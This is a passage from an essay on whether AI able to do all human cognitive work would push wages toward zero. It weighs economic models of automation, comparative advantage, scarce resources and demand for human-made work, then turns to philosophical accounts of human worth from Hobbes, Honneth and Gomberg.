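These figures are only a loose guide to wages, because nobody knows whether software needs as much compute as a brain to do the same job. If it needs a thousandth as much, machines overtake people far sooner. Estimates of the brain's compute also vary by a factor of a thousand, so if the lowest implied a wage of $5 an hour, the highest would imply $5,000.

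### Why average wages rise in this model

Restrepo proves that workers as a group always earn at least as much as they did before compute could do any work. He imagines a few of them moving to a "no-AGI zone" where they produce everything the old way. Their output there would equal their old wage, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their present wage. If the old wage were higher, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy it would already have happened. So the present wage must be at least as high as the old one.

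For each hour of work in the example, a teacher who leaves for the zone makes half a report and half a lesson, while one who stays can buy five reports and half a lesson.

The teacher gains only because compute is better at writing reports than at teaching, and people lose such gains when machines catch up at the work people do relatively best. If compute could teach 1,000 lessons an hour as well as write 1,000 reports, a lesson would be worth one report again, and the teacher's hour would buy what it bought before machines. If compute instead got twice as good at both, nothing would change for the teacher, because each unit of compute would be worth twice as much but replacing a lesson would take half as many units.

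Automated research could also raise pay. In an extension of the model, compute does scientific work, and the resulting technology multiplies all output, including what people produce. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and ideas became harder to find at a rate that let technology grow a third as fast, wages would grow by nearly 7 per cent a year. Output would grow by nearly 27 per cent, so labour's share of income would still fall towards zero.

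The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, unlike today's economy. Suppose the 100 people have 99 units of compute that can write reports but cannot yet teach. Reports are plentiful, lessons are scarce, and teachers as a group take half of all income. An hour's teaching buys 495 reports and half a lesson. Once the software can also teach, an hour's teaching buys five reports and half a lesson. That is ten times as many reports as in the world without machines, but 99 per cent fewer than just before the software could teach. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in general terms in *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's chapter. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation, and call the benefits "much less assured".

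They also question the assumption that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. People in the no-AGI zone need fields, power and tools, and have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in this case, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and returns to land combined would still rise, though this would not help a farmer who rents.

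Tools raise the same problem. In Simon's wage equation, a good that takes half an hour of work and 0.4 units of capital leaves a wage of 1.12 an hour when the interest rate is 10 per cent. If AI made capital so profitable that the interest rate rose to 40 per cent, the capital would cost 0.56 and the wage would fall to 0.88. At 150 per cent the wage would be zero. Workers in the zone would use the same tools in the same way as before, but they would be poorer because the tools' owners could earn more elsewhere.

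### Land, energy and subsistence

Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for Epoch AI, argues that scarce inputs could push wages below subsistence, the least a person can live on. He starts from a standard formula for a country's output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *A* is the level of technology (not Restrepo's *A*), *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *W* is land. The exponents are all positive and add up to 1. An AGI that can do any job adds to *L* just as another person would. The wage is again labour's marginal product:

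wage = *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Because *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so more labour lowers the wage unless something else grows to make up for it.

With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage falls by 94 per cent if AGI multiplies labour a thousandfold while capital and land stay fixed. Barnett worries about this in the short run. Labour could outgrow capital because computing hardware has been doubling every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take decades of planning and permits. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same fall in a similar model, and adds that the rent AI owners earn on each machine falls along with the wage.

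If capital grows a thousandfold along with labour and only land is fixed, the wage halves, and a doubling of technology would cancel the loss. A worker who now earns fifty times subsistence would sink to it only after labour and capital had both grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Fixed land therefore lowers wages very slowly in this formula, but the formula may understate the fall because it keeps the landowners' share of income at a tenth however scarce land becomes. Food also takes far more land than most products, so its price would rise faster than prices in general, and a subsistence wage has to buy food.

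Barnett expects technological progress to outweigh these pressures for years, possibly even after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stops improving, firms can still add machines. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited farmland held wages near subsistence in much the same way.

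In that older economy, if wages dropped too low, people died or had fewer children, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. Once machines can do all the work, wages can fall as low as the cost of powering a machine. If that is less than the cost of feeding a person, nothing in the labour market keeps wages high enough to live on.

Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He calls these guesses. The 20-year estimate already accounts for fast innovation, laws that protect human workers, and customers who prefer them. His forecast covers only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, public benefits or charity.

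Trammell takes nearly the opposite starting point in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In the simplest models, he says, wages rise after full automation even as labour's share of income collapses. He compares workers to Italians, who earn a tiny part of the world's income but more than they would without billions of capable foreigners to trade with.

The reasoning holds as long as newcomers bring, or build, enough of everything else. Doubling the number of workers along with the factories, roads and power stations leaves each worker as productive as before. AGI would lower wages this way only if something essential to production were fixed in supply. The obvious candidates are natural resources, which are now a small part of the economy. Trammell notes that mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American output. This is some reason to doubt that scarce resources will make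 wages crash in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about an economy many thousands of times larger, where resources that are cheap today could take a much larger share.

### Gradual and sudden falls

Restrepo describes two very different transitions that could eventually bring wages to the same level. In a compute-binding transition, software can already do the work, and only a shortage of compute delays automation. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful, but automation is delayed until software can do the job.

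In the example, if software could write reports and teach from the start, and compute grew slowly from nothing to 99 units, the price of a lesson would climb smoothly from one report to ten and stay there, and nobody's pay would fall. If the 99 units already existed and the software could write reports first, teachers' pay would drop from 495 reports an hour to five on the day it could also teach. They would lose all at once the large premium they had earned as the only source of something scarce. In both cases people with the same skill end up with the same wage, but in the second they may have taken out mortgages based on the old one.

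Thompson and colleagues expect a shortage of compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and software to hold back others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades on many tasks that machines could already do, even if costs halved every year. Part of their case is already out of date. They took the best AI score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test in August 2025, 16 per cent, as a sign that AGI might be a long way off, but GPT-6 Astra later did well on the test's successor. Their point about cost is still relevant, since many small jobs are not worth the price of the best models.

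Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages can collapse before machines can do everything. Their economy consists of many small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. People can do all tasks. Wages are high while labour is scarcer than capital, which stops being true once the automated share of tasks reaches

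(*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Suppose there are 10 units of capital and 1 of labour, so that the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, each automated task gets 10/0.8 = 12.5 units of capital, and each remaining task gets 1/0.2 = 5 units of labour. Labour is the scarcer, and people command a premium. At 91 per cent both figures are 11. There are now so many people for the few remaining tasks that some go back to work alongside the machines, at a machine's rate of pay.

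In this case, where tasks substitute very poorly for one another, wages rise faster and faster until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated. Once automation reaches around 83 per cent, wages fall by about 85 per cent. This happens while machines still can't do about a tenth of tasks, so the many things AI can't do may not protect a worker's pay, even over the next year.

Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which spreads capital over more tasks, and saving, which adds capital. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, saving keeps up, and output and wages both grow at a familiar pace. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. The paper's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, and the wage after the collapse is 0.5, so wages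 would fall to little more than a third of their initial level while the economy grew by 18 per cent a year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but some tasks stay out of reach. Wages also collapse, but they recover from about the ninth year, once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again.

A fixed resource makes the outlook worse. If a tenth of income goes to owners of some mineral that nobody can produce more of, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slow scenario, and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

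Korinek and Suh's model ends no worse than Restrepo's, measured from the same starting point. It assumes that a unit of capital does as much of any automated task as a unit of labour, so people have no comparative advantage. The wage under full automation then equals the wage with no automation, which is also the lowest wage that Restrepo's proof allows. Wages collapse only relative to their high level under partial automation. How far they would really fall depends on how much capital it takes to replace a person and on whether machines remain better at some tasks than others, and the model can't determine either.

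### The comparative advantage dispute

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith, makes the best-known optimistic argument. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. He reasons as Simon did about bookkeepers and stenographers, with compute as the scarce resource.

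In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute can provide $1,000 of value as a doctor for an hour or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor provides $200. Using the AI as a doctor loses $1,000 of value, so the patient sees the human. Smith adds that the argument holds however much compute there is, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it, and the cost of diverting it to medicine would keep rising. In a rich enough society, people might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

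When Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that such jobs were possible, not that they were certain. His argument depends on a scarce input that AI uses and people do not, such as compute. Energy and land do not qualify because people use them too, and Smith thinks horses lost out largely because cars made better use of city land and human attention. He therefore favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

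His claim about the rising value of compute is doubtful. In Restrepo's model, the value of an extra unit of compute falls during a compute-binding transition and then levels off, because the best uses fill up and new compute goes to less valuable ones. If engineering jobs worth $2,000 ran out and the next best use of the gigaflop were worth $50, the AI would also see patients. The same thing happens in the reports-and-lessons economy once it has more than one unit of compute. Restrepo's teachers keep their jobs, but their pay stops rising.

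The same reasoning applies to the limits Smith wants on compute. Suppose a law made compute so scarce that a unit cost $5,000 instead of $0.50. The teacher's wage would rise from half a cent to $50, but the price of a report would also rise ten-thousandfold, so an hour's teaching would still buy ten reports. The law would help people only by leaving them more land and energy, which is Smith's argument for it. If it left less than one unit of compute for the 100 people, it would make them poorer.

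Barnett objects that comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages, so workers could still end up like Wiener's man digging for pennies. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same point against the writer David Oks, arguing that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay. According to the essay, most workers also probably lack the unwritten, strategic knowledge that makes a person useful beside an AI.

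In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, Steve Newman questions whether people would keep the jobs at all. The arithmetic assumes that a human lesson and a machine lesson are equally good. But work uses up other things besides the worker's time, such as a pupil's limited hours, and a worse worker wastes them. Nobody would choose a human surgeon over a machine with a better success rate in order to save on compute. Suppose an hour with the machine is worth $20 to a pupil and costs half a cent, while an hour with a human teacher is worth $15. She would not take the human lesson even for free, because someone would have to pay her about $5 to make it as good a deal. The teacher could not earn even half a cent, and would earn nothing unless compute cost more than $5 a lesson.

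Trammell concedes that wages could fall to zero for a closely related reason. As machine services improve, the main thing customers give up by using a human one is their time. He expects that most people who prefer a driverless taxi would eventually turn down a ride with a human driver even if it were free.

The cost of arranging the work can also exceed the wage. If a parent values time at $20 an hour and spends one minute booking a lesson, that minute costs 33 cents, more than sixty times what the teacher earns when compute is cheap. Newman adds that the jobs where people have the advantage may change faster than anyone can retrain. Demirer and colleagues, who study why AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps, prove that however much better a person is at one step, handovers can still make it cheapest to give that step to AI, depending on the steps next to it.

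These objections matter less when compute is expensive, because human work is then worth more. A $50 lesson is easily worth the minute it takes to book. The objections matter most in the scenario people worry about, where human work is worth half a cent and almost any inconvenience is enough to stop people from buying it.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models jobs and pay together in an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but help others work together. Before AI, a coder or writer earns 4.15 and a coordinator 2.41. Then an AI arrives that matches the average person working alone and costs 1 per copy to run. Everyone keeps a job, because teams that mix coders and writers still outperform the AI, but pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as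 they like, which removes the scarcity that supported wages.

Some workers lose less than the fall in pay suggests. In the model's figures, the price of what they produce also drops by nearly a third, so a coder can buy about as much of it as before, and only the coordinators are clearly worse off. When the AI's skills exceed those of every human, pay falls much further, to 0.39 for specialists and 0.48 for coordinators.

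People keep these jobs only because they will accept such wages. If people in the model refuse to work for less than 1, a small improvement in how well AIs work together makes firms without people cheaper, and the employment of coders and writers drops from twelve to zero at once. A minimum wage, or a benefit that people prefer to very low pay, could have the same effect in a real economy. That would be a poor reason to abolish either, since the jobs lost would be ones that did not pay enough to live on. Imas and colleagues limit their results to AI that has only just passed human ability in everything, and do not say what happens as it improves further.

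### Which assumption does the work

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone. If the cognitive substitute were uneven and expensive, and land and energy were plentiful, most people's wages would still buy more than their grandparents' did, though nearly all the growth would go to others. For labour to become almost worthless, machines would have to catch up at everything people do, resources would have to run short, or customers would have to reject human workers even for free. Each of these is plausible, and they are more plausible together over a century than separately over a decade. Wages could fall sharply from today's level under weaker conditions, such as automation outpacing investment for a few years, and theoretical results about the long run would be little comfort to the people affected.

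| Result | Assumption that produces it | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| People always have some task worth doing (Smith) | Compute is limited and has better uses | Human work that wastes something scarce, such as a pupil's hour |
| Average wages end up higher than in a world without compute (Restrepo) | Labour and compute are the only scarce inputs | Scarce land or energy, or tools that cost much more to finance |
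| Labour's share of income falls to zero (Restrepo, Trammell) | Compute can do all essential work and keeps growing | A limit on compute, or lasting demand for human work |
| Pay drops suddenly for a given skill (Restrepo) | Compute is already plentiful when the software arrives | Scarce compute, which makes the change gradual |
| Wages collapse while people still have tasks of their own (Korinek and Suh) | Automation outpaces the growth of capital | Faster investment or slower automation |
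| Wages fall below subsistence (Barnett, for Epoch AI) | Land and energy are fixed, and technical progress eventually stops | Continued innovation, or limits on the resources machines can take |
| People keep their jobs at much lower pay (Imas and colleagues) | Workers accept whatever wage competes with the cost of compute | A minimum wage, or a better alternative to working |

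## Work that people want done by people

The pupil who would turn down even a free human lesson cares only about how much she learns, but other buyers also care who does the work. A woman who hires a singer for her mother's funeral could play a recording instead, which would cost less and might sound better. If enough work is like this, premise 4 could fail even if machines do everything better than people, because buyers would not want a machine's version.

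Daniel Susskind thinks economists should stop listing tasks that machines can't do, and he looks for lasting human work in tasks that people want done by people. He separates a task's outcome from the process that produces it. Automation reaches what he calls a preference limit where people prefer a human process, and a moral limit where they believe a human ought to do the task regardless of preference.

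### Preferring a person

Susskind traces these preferences to aesthetics, achievement and empathy. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. Sports fans like to see people push the limits of human ability, so a sprint between two humanoid robots would probably draw a smaller crowd than an Olympic final.

Empathy has a cognitive part, working out what another person feels, and an affective part, feeling it with them. Susskind thinks machines already do the cognitive part well, sometimes better than people. He sees no progress on the affective part and expects none unless somebody builds a machine that has feelings. A dying man who wants somebody to share his fear would not get that from software, even if its replies were well worded.

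Many jobs that seem to depend on empathy do not. Shops replaced many friendly cashiers with automated checkouts because most customers just wanted to pay for their shopping. Accountants and financial advisers have lost work to software in the same way. A rough test is whether clients would keep an appointment if their problem had gone away the day before. Few people would still visit their tax accountant, though a widow might want to see her priest.

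### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who wondered whether sponsors and professional tournaments would survive once the best player was a machine. He put his hopes in "centaur chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, and for a while such teams were stronger than programs alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for a day by playing against itself, then played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing one. A human partner probably no longer adds anything to the best chess programs.

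Ordinary human chess did better than Kasparov's alternative. At the end of 2022, The New York Times judged chess more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. A free phone app plays better than Magnus Carlsen, yet people spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching programs, as Trammell notes in his essay for Forethought.

Chess is good evidence that a preference for people can last after machines surpass them. Nobody disputes that computers play better, and people have still preferred to watch human players for almost thirty years. But this preference supports few jobs. Only about two thousand people have ever become grandmasters, and most of them need to coach, write or stream to make a living. Millions of new fans create very few new professionals, because spectators want to see the best players and one game can reach all of them at once.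 Other performers have the same problem. Trammell puts the wages of the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector at under 0.6 per cent of national output, or about 1 per cent of all wages.

### Decisions that people think a human must make

Criminal sentencing is the usual example of a moral limit on automation. Some philosophers hold that only a rational being can make a moral judgement, and that a machine could at most copy one. Others hold that someone must answer for the sentence, or that the judge and defendant share a human standing that makes the judgement bearable. Another argument is that human judges can explain their decisions. Susskind finds this weak because it depends on results, and machines may come to explain their decisions better than people do. Doctors asked to justify a diagnosis, for instance, often appeal to instinct.

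Advances in AI can undermine any moral limit on its use unless that limit doesn't depend on results. Someone who insists on a human judge for a reason unrelated to results has to accept that some defendants will get worse sentences than a machine would have given them. Susskind expects this to get harder to accept as the gap between human and machine sentencing widens.

Even a firm moral limit on automation may protect only a small part of a job. If deciding cases took a tenth of a judge's current hours and software did the rest, including reading the files, researching the law and drafting the judgment, a tenth as many judges could handle the same cases.

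Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation for about 30 per cent of the occupations with today's AI, and for 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than people, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*. Much of the resistance was therefore about quality or cost. A narrow group of occupations stayed off-limits however good the AI was, because respondents found automating them morally repugnant, according to slides from Victoria University of Wellington. The survey recorded only opinions, and respondents did not have to pay more or wait longer for a human.

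### The relational sector

In his essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas makes the most developed argument that such work could support a large part of the economy. The essay is about what would still be in short supply if machines could make almost everything. He expects workers to move into a "relational sector", which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services for which a human's involvement is part of the value. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists and tailors as well as artists. It would also include a doctor who delivered the diagnosis and supported the patient while software did everything else, if patients would pay extra for a human to do those things.

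His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay. At most, this suggests that customers value being served by people, since better seats have nothing to do with who serves them and the company had no machine that could do everything a barista does.

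When machines made food cheap, Americans ate more but spent much of what they saved on other things, which created jobs outside farming. Imas cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Imas infers that when machines make most goods cheap, people will spend more on things machines cannot mass-produce. Rich households already devote more of their spending to such things. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

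A formula from Trammell's essay shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods she gets, *L* is the hours of live music or other human work she gets, and e is about 2.72. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so she has only a mild taste for people. Each person can supply one hour, which keeps *L* at 1, while *K* can grow. Prices are proportional to what one more unit is worth to her, which is 10e⁻ᴷ for machine-made goods and e⁻ᴸ for human work.

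She spends 9 per cent of her budget on human work when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when it is 5, and 99 per cent when it is 10. Her spending shifts because a tenth unit of machine-made goods is worth almost nothing to someone who already has nine, even though the music has not improved. An hour of the musician's work buys a tenth of a unit of machine-made goods when *K* is 1 and about 810 units when *K* is 10.

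Trammell does not think this will happen, because people keep inventing new goods. Suppose machine output doubles from 5 to 10, but somebody also invents a second machine-made good that she values as much as the first, so she gets 5 of each. The share of her spending that goes to human work then falls from 52 to 35 per cent instead of rising to 99. An hour of music still buys 5.5 units, so the musician is no poorer, but the labour share has dropped.

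Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that singers will one day earn nearly all income, since herders will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts. A thousand years later, singers still earn almost none of the world's income, because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet a population hundreds of times richer than it was then spends almost none of its income on them. So billionaires' spending today is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are as rich.

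Imas replies that factories replaced artisans when most households were still short of basic goods, so people were bound to choose the cheaper shirt. He accepts that the labour share may fall and argues only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy, which is a weaker claim than his critics sometimes suppose. His best evidence is that education, care, hospitality and similar services keep growing. But schools and hospitals have so far had no alternative to hiring people, so these sectors would have grown in the same way even if parents and patients had cared only about results. Their growth therefore cannot show how much of the spending reflected a preference for human workers.

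### What people pay when they know

Experiments can separate the two by giving people the same work and changing only what they believe about who made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they thought an AI model had written it or helped write it. The penalty persisted even though the researchers tried several ways to remove it. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes six experiments, with nearly 3,000 people in all according to Nautilus, in which participants valued the same artwork less when its label credited AI. However, the human artist's advantage depended on the comparison with AI. Columbia Business School reports that people who saw the work with no mention of AI did not value it more highly.

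People's ratings of AI writing do not always match what they will pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half knew that it came from AI. They were then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing, they would give up to see the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a moderate difference. Yet the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even the roughly 36 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so.

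The result has limits because readers were already halfway through a short story, the sums were tiny, and their choices were private. People may buy human work partly to be seen supporting it. But surveys that ask whether people would pay extra for a human probably measure their opinion of AI more than their spending.

When Imas and Graelin Mandel took real bids for art prints, telling bidders that a print was the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent and of AI-made prints by 21 per cent. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. These results are encouraging for artists who sell unique pieces, but less so for workers in general, because scarce things that nobody made, such as a private beach, can also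 satisfy a taste for what others cannot have.

Sometimes people like the machine's work more. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) describes an experiment with advertising copy and slogans for campaigns such as "stop racism". Text written by ChatGPT alone got the highest average satisfaction. Participants who knew the source rated the human work more highly, but MIT Sloan reports that they did not rate the AI's work lower. Abel and Johnson also cite studies in which people who did not know the source preferred AI pictures to human ones.

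### When nobody can tell

In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the readers who thought they were reading a human-written story were reading one written by AI. If buyers can't tell the difference, a seller can charge for human work and supply AI work instead.

Suppose buyers would pay £30 for a handmade mug and £10 for an identical one made by a machine, but half the mugs labelled "handmade" are fakes. A buyer who knows this will pay about £20. A potter who needs £25 to cover her time stops selling, so a larger share of the remaining mugs are fakes and the price falls towards £10. Potters can then no longer earn a living from handmade mugs, even though buyers want them as much as before.

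Certificates could prevent this, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to grow. Some online booksellers already require publishers to label AI-generated books. Work done in the customer's presence needs no certificate, at least until robots can pass for people. Haircuts, childminding and live music are therefore safer than illustration or ghostwriting, which buyers receive as files.

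### When the machine is much better

Restrepo grants that a therapist's human touch may be hard to replicate, but he argues that enough compute could make up for its absence. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, has perfect information about the patient, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human, and he asks whether a parent would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked warmth.

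In his model, a machine can replicate the human touch with enough compute, so a therapist, like the hotel pianist, could keep her clientele only by charging less than the machine costs.

The argument is persuasive about the sick child, because the parent wants a healthy child and the doctor is a means to that. It is weaker for the funeral singer. If the customer wants a person to sing, no amount of compute will make a recording what she asked for. Restrepo assumes that compute can replicate every kind of work, which rules out such cases, so his model can't show that they are rare.

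For a related reason, Susskind doubts the limits he proposes. A big enough improvement in the outcome can outweigh almost anyone's preference for a human process. Tastes can also change. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program would have to wander the world and feel loneliness and grief before it could compose great music. Susskind suggests that listeners might one day value a piece because a machine wrote it, in awe of a system that could draw on the recorded experience of all humanity. Children who grow up with patient, well-informed machine tutors may not share their parents' idea of what a teacher has to be.

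### How many people could it employ?

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and similar services, a little under a third of the total. That count includes the record-keeping, cleaning and lesson-planning in those jobs, most of which customers would be happy to have machines do. If human contact took up only a quarter of the hours and machines did the rest, the same demand would support about 12 million full-time jobs. Employment in these services would stay at its current level only if people bought four times as much human contact when the rest became cheap.

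Jobs that involve personal contact might provide enough work, but they take up the customer's time as well as the worker's. Suppose half the population works 30 hours a week, with one customer at a time. The average person, children included, would then have to spend 15 hours a week as a customer. Patients in care homes could easily use that much. Small children could too, but their care would employ fewer people because a nursery worker minds several at once. Most healthy adults would need many hours of services such as dancing lessons to reach the average. Tailors and furniture-makers don't use up their customers' time, but it is easier to pass off machine-made goods as human work than to fake personal contact.

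The number of jobs this demand supports depends on why people prefer a person. People who want to see human achievement, such as chess fans, spend most of their money on a few stars. People who want company or care can't all share the same carer, so their demand supports many more jobs, though these would probably pay as badly as home care does now. Trammell adds that the very rich may compete for status by owning companies and rockets instead of hiring large staffs.

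A preference for work done by people could plausibly keep tens of millions of people employed in a country like the United States. It is much less likely to give most adults a wage that keeps up with the rest of the economy.

### What the customer is paying for

If customers had a machine that thinks as well as a worker, the change in the worker's price would show what they had been paying for. A translator's price would collapse. Magnus Carlsen's earnings from chess have survived the arrival of free programs that choose better moves, so nobody is paying him for the moves alone. Funeral singers are likewise paid for more than the sound of their singing.

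Such work weakens premise 4, because a cognitive substitute cannot undercut the price of human labour here simply by thinking better. It does not support premise 1. The people who do the work still need general cognition, since a companion has to follow a story and a judge has to understand the case. But the machine would have that ability too, so the customer pays extra only for the worker being human.

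Everyone is human, so being human would on its own earn each worker about the same. But customers who care who does the work rarely care only that the worker is human. They may also care about the worker's age, accent or looks, which is far from valuing people for who they are, and many countries have tried for decades to stop employers from hiring on those grounds.

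## Three meanings of human worth: price, contribution and dignity

Premise 5 is that a person's worth depends on what others will pay for their work. This is nearly true by definition if worth means price, as it did for Thomas Hobbes. It is doubtful if worth means what a person contributes to others, and it confuses dignity with price if worth means dignity in Immanuel Kant's sense. AI raises the hardest questions about dignity, because Kant tied it to reason.

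### Price

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is, "as of all other things, his price", meaning what someone would give for the use of his power. In his examples, a good general is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peace, while an honest judge is worth more in peace. Hobbes added that the buyer sets the price, so people aren't worth more because they rate themselves highly.

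A translator whose clients have all switched to software is like the general in peacetime. She translates as well as ever, but nobody needs her to. If premises 1 to 4 are true, most people will end up in her position, and AI will have made them worth very little in Hobbes's sense.

Even Hobbes made worth depend on more than wages. His list of powers includes strength, good looks, eloquence and practical skill, but also money, friends, a good reputation and being loved or feared. AI that could replace human cognition would lower the value of eloquence and many practical skills, but not of friends. It could make money count for more, since money would buy the machines. A retired shipowner would therefore keep most of his price, while a translator with no savings would lose most of hers.

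Hobbes also used the word "dignity", but for the public worth that the state gives a person through an office or title, and can take back. He thought that employing a man in difficult work honours him, and that refusing him such work when he asks for it dishonours him.

Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes made it a law of nature that everyone should acknowledge others as their natural equals, so he did not think people may look down on those who fetch a low price. His reason was partly that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help. That reason is a poor basis for equality in a world of very capable machines, because it fails once someone is too well defended for anyone else to threaten.

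### Contribution

People also earn esteem for work that has no price, such as bringing up children or running a village choir. Axel Honneth (1995), drawing on the philosopher Hegel and the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, based his theory of society on the idea that people come to value themselves through recognition from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, Honneth holds that people gain self-confidence from those who love them, self-respect from legal rights, and self-esteem from society's recognition of what they accomplish.

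In older societies a person's honour came with the rank of their group. Modern societies replaced it with respect owed equally to everyone and esteem that people must keep earning through individual achievement. A worker whom AI replaces therefore loses a source of esteem but keeps the respect, as long as their rights don't depend on having a job. A foreign engineer whose visa expires when the job ends, for example, can lose both.

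In a later essay, *Trabalho e reconhecimento*, Honneth argues that fairly organised work must pay enough for a decent life and must let workers understand their tasks as a contribution to the community. If a company kept its accountants on full pay to approve its software's output without reading it, they would earn a decent living, but it is hard to see what they would be contributing.

Paul Gomberg (2016), a philosopher in the Marxist tradition, makes contribution the centre of a theory of justice in *Why Distributive Justice Is Impossible but Contributive Justice Would Work*. He wants all able people to share both simple and complex work, so that a surgeon would also mop the ward and a cleaner would also learn something difficult. He thinks this is necessary because people naturally admire the mastery of hard tasks and can't decide to admire mopping as much as surgery. If some people only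 ever mop, others will look down on them. Sayer, who takes up Gomberg's idea, adds that a boring job dulls the mind of the person doing it.

If contribution means the difference a person makes, AI could end someone's contribution without making her any less skilled. Suppose a volunteer cooks lunch for 30 pensioners every Thursday, and they go without if she stays at home. Then the council installs a kitchen that can cook by itself. She cooks as well as before, but the pensioners would now eat without her, so her contribution has fallen from 30 lunches to none.

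But esteem doesn't depend much on that difference. People admire a lifeboat volunteer who pulls a child out of the sea for her courage and her willingness to take a share of the work, even if a second volunteer was about to rescue the child. They also still admire chess players, though programs can beat them.

Gomberg considers the objection that some people will always contribute less than others and replies that this doesn't matter. He says John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* is a greater work than Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor*, but Kittay made an important point and people rightly esteem her for it. This is a good answer for people whose contributions are surpassed, but it is less help to people whose contributions aren't needed. Gomberg also expects that if too many people wanted to do particle physics, some would move to fields such as public health, where others needed them more, but an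 AI that could fully substitute for human cognition would crowd every field at once.

His comparison with parenthood is more convincing. A child at bedtime wants her own father to read to her, even if a machine does the voices better. AI could therefore replace much of what people contribute to a society's output, but not what they contribute to the lives of particular people who want it from them. Whether that would be enough for most adults to keep feeling useful is partly a psychological question.

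### Dignity

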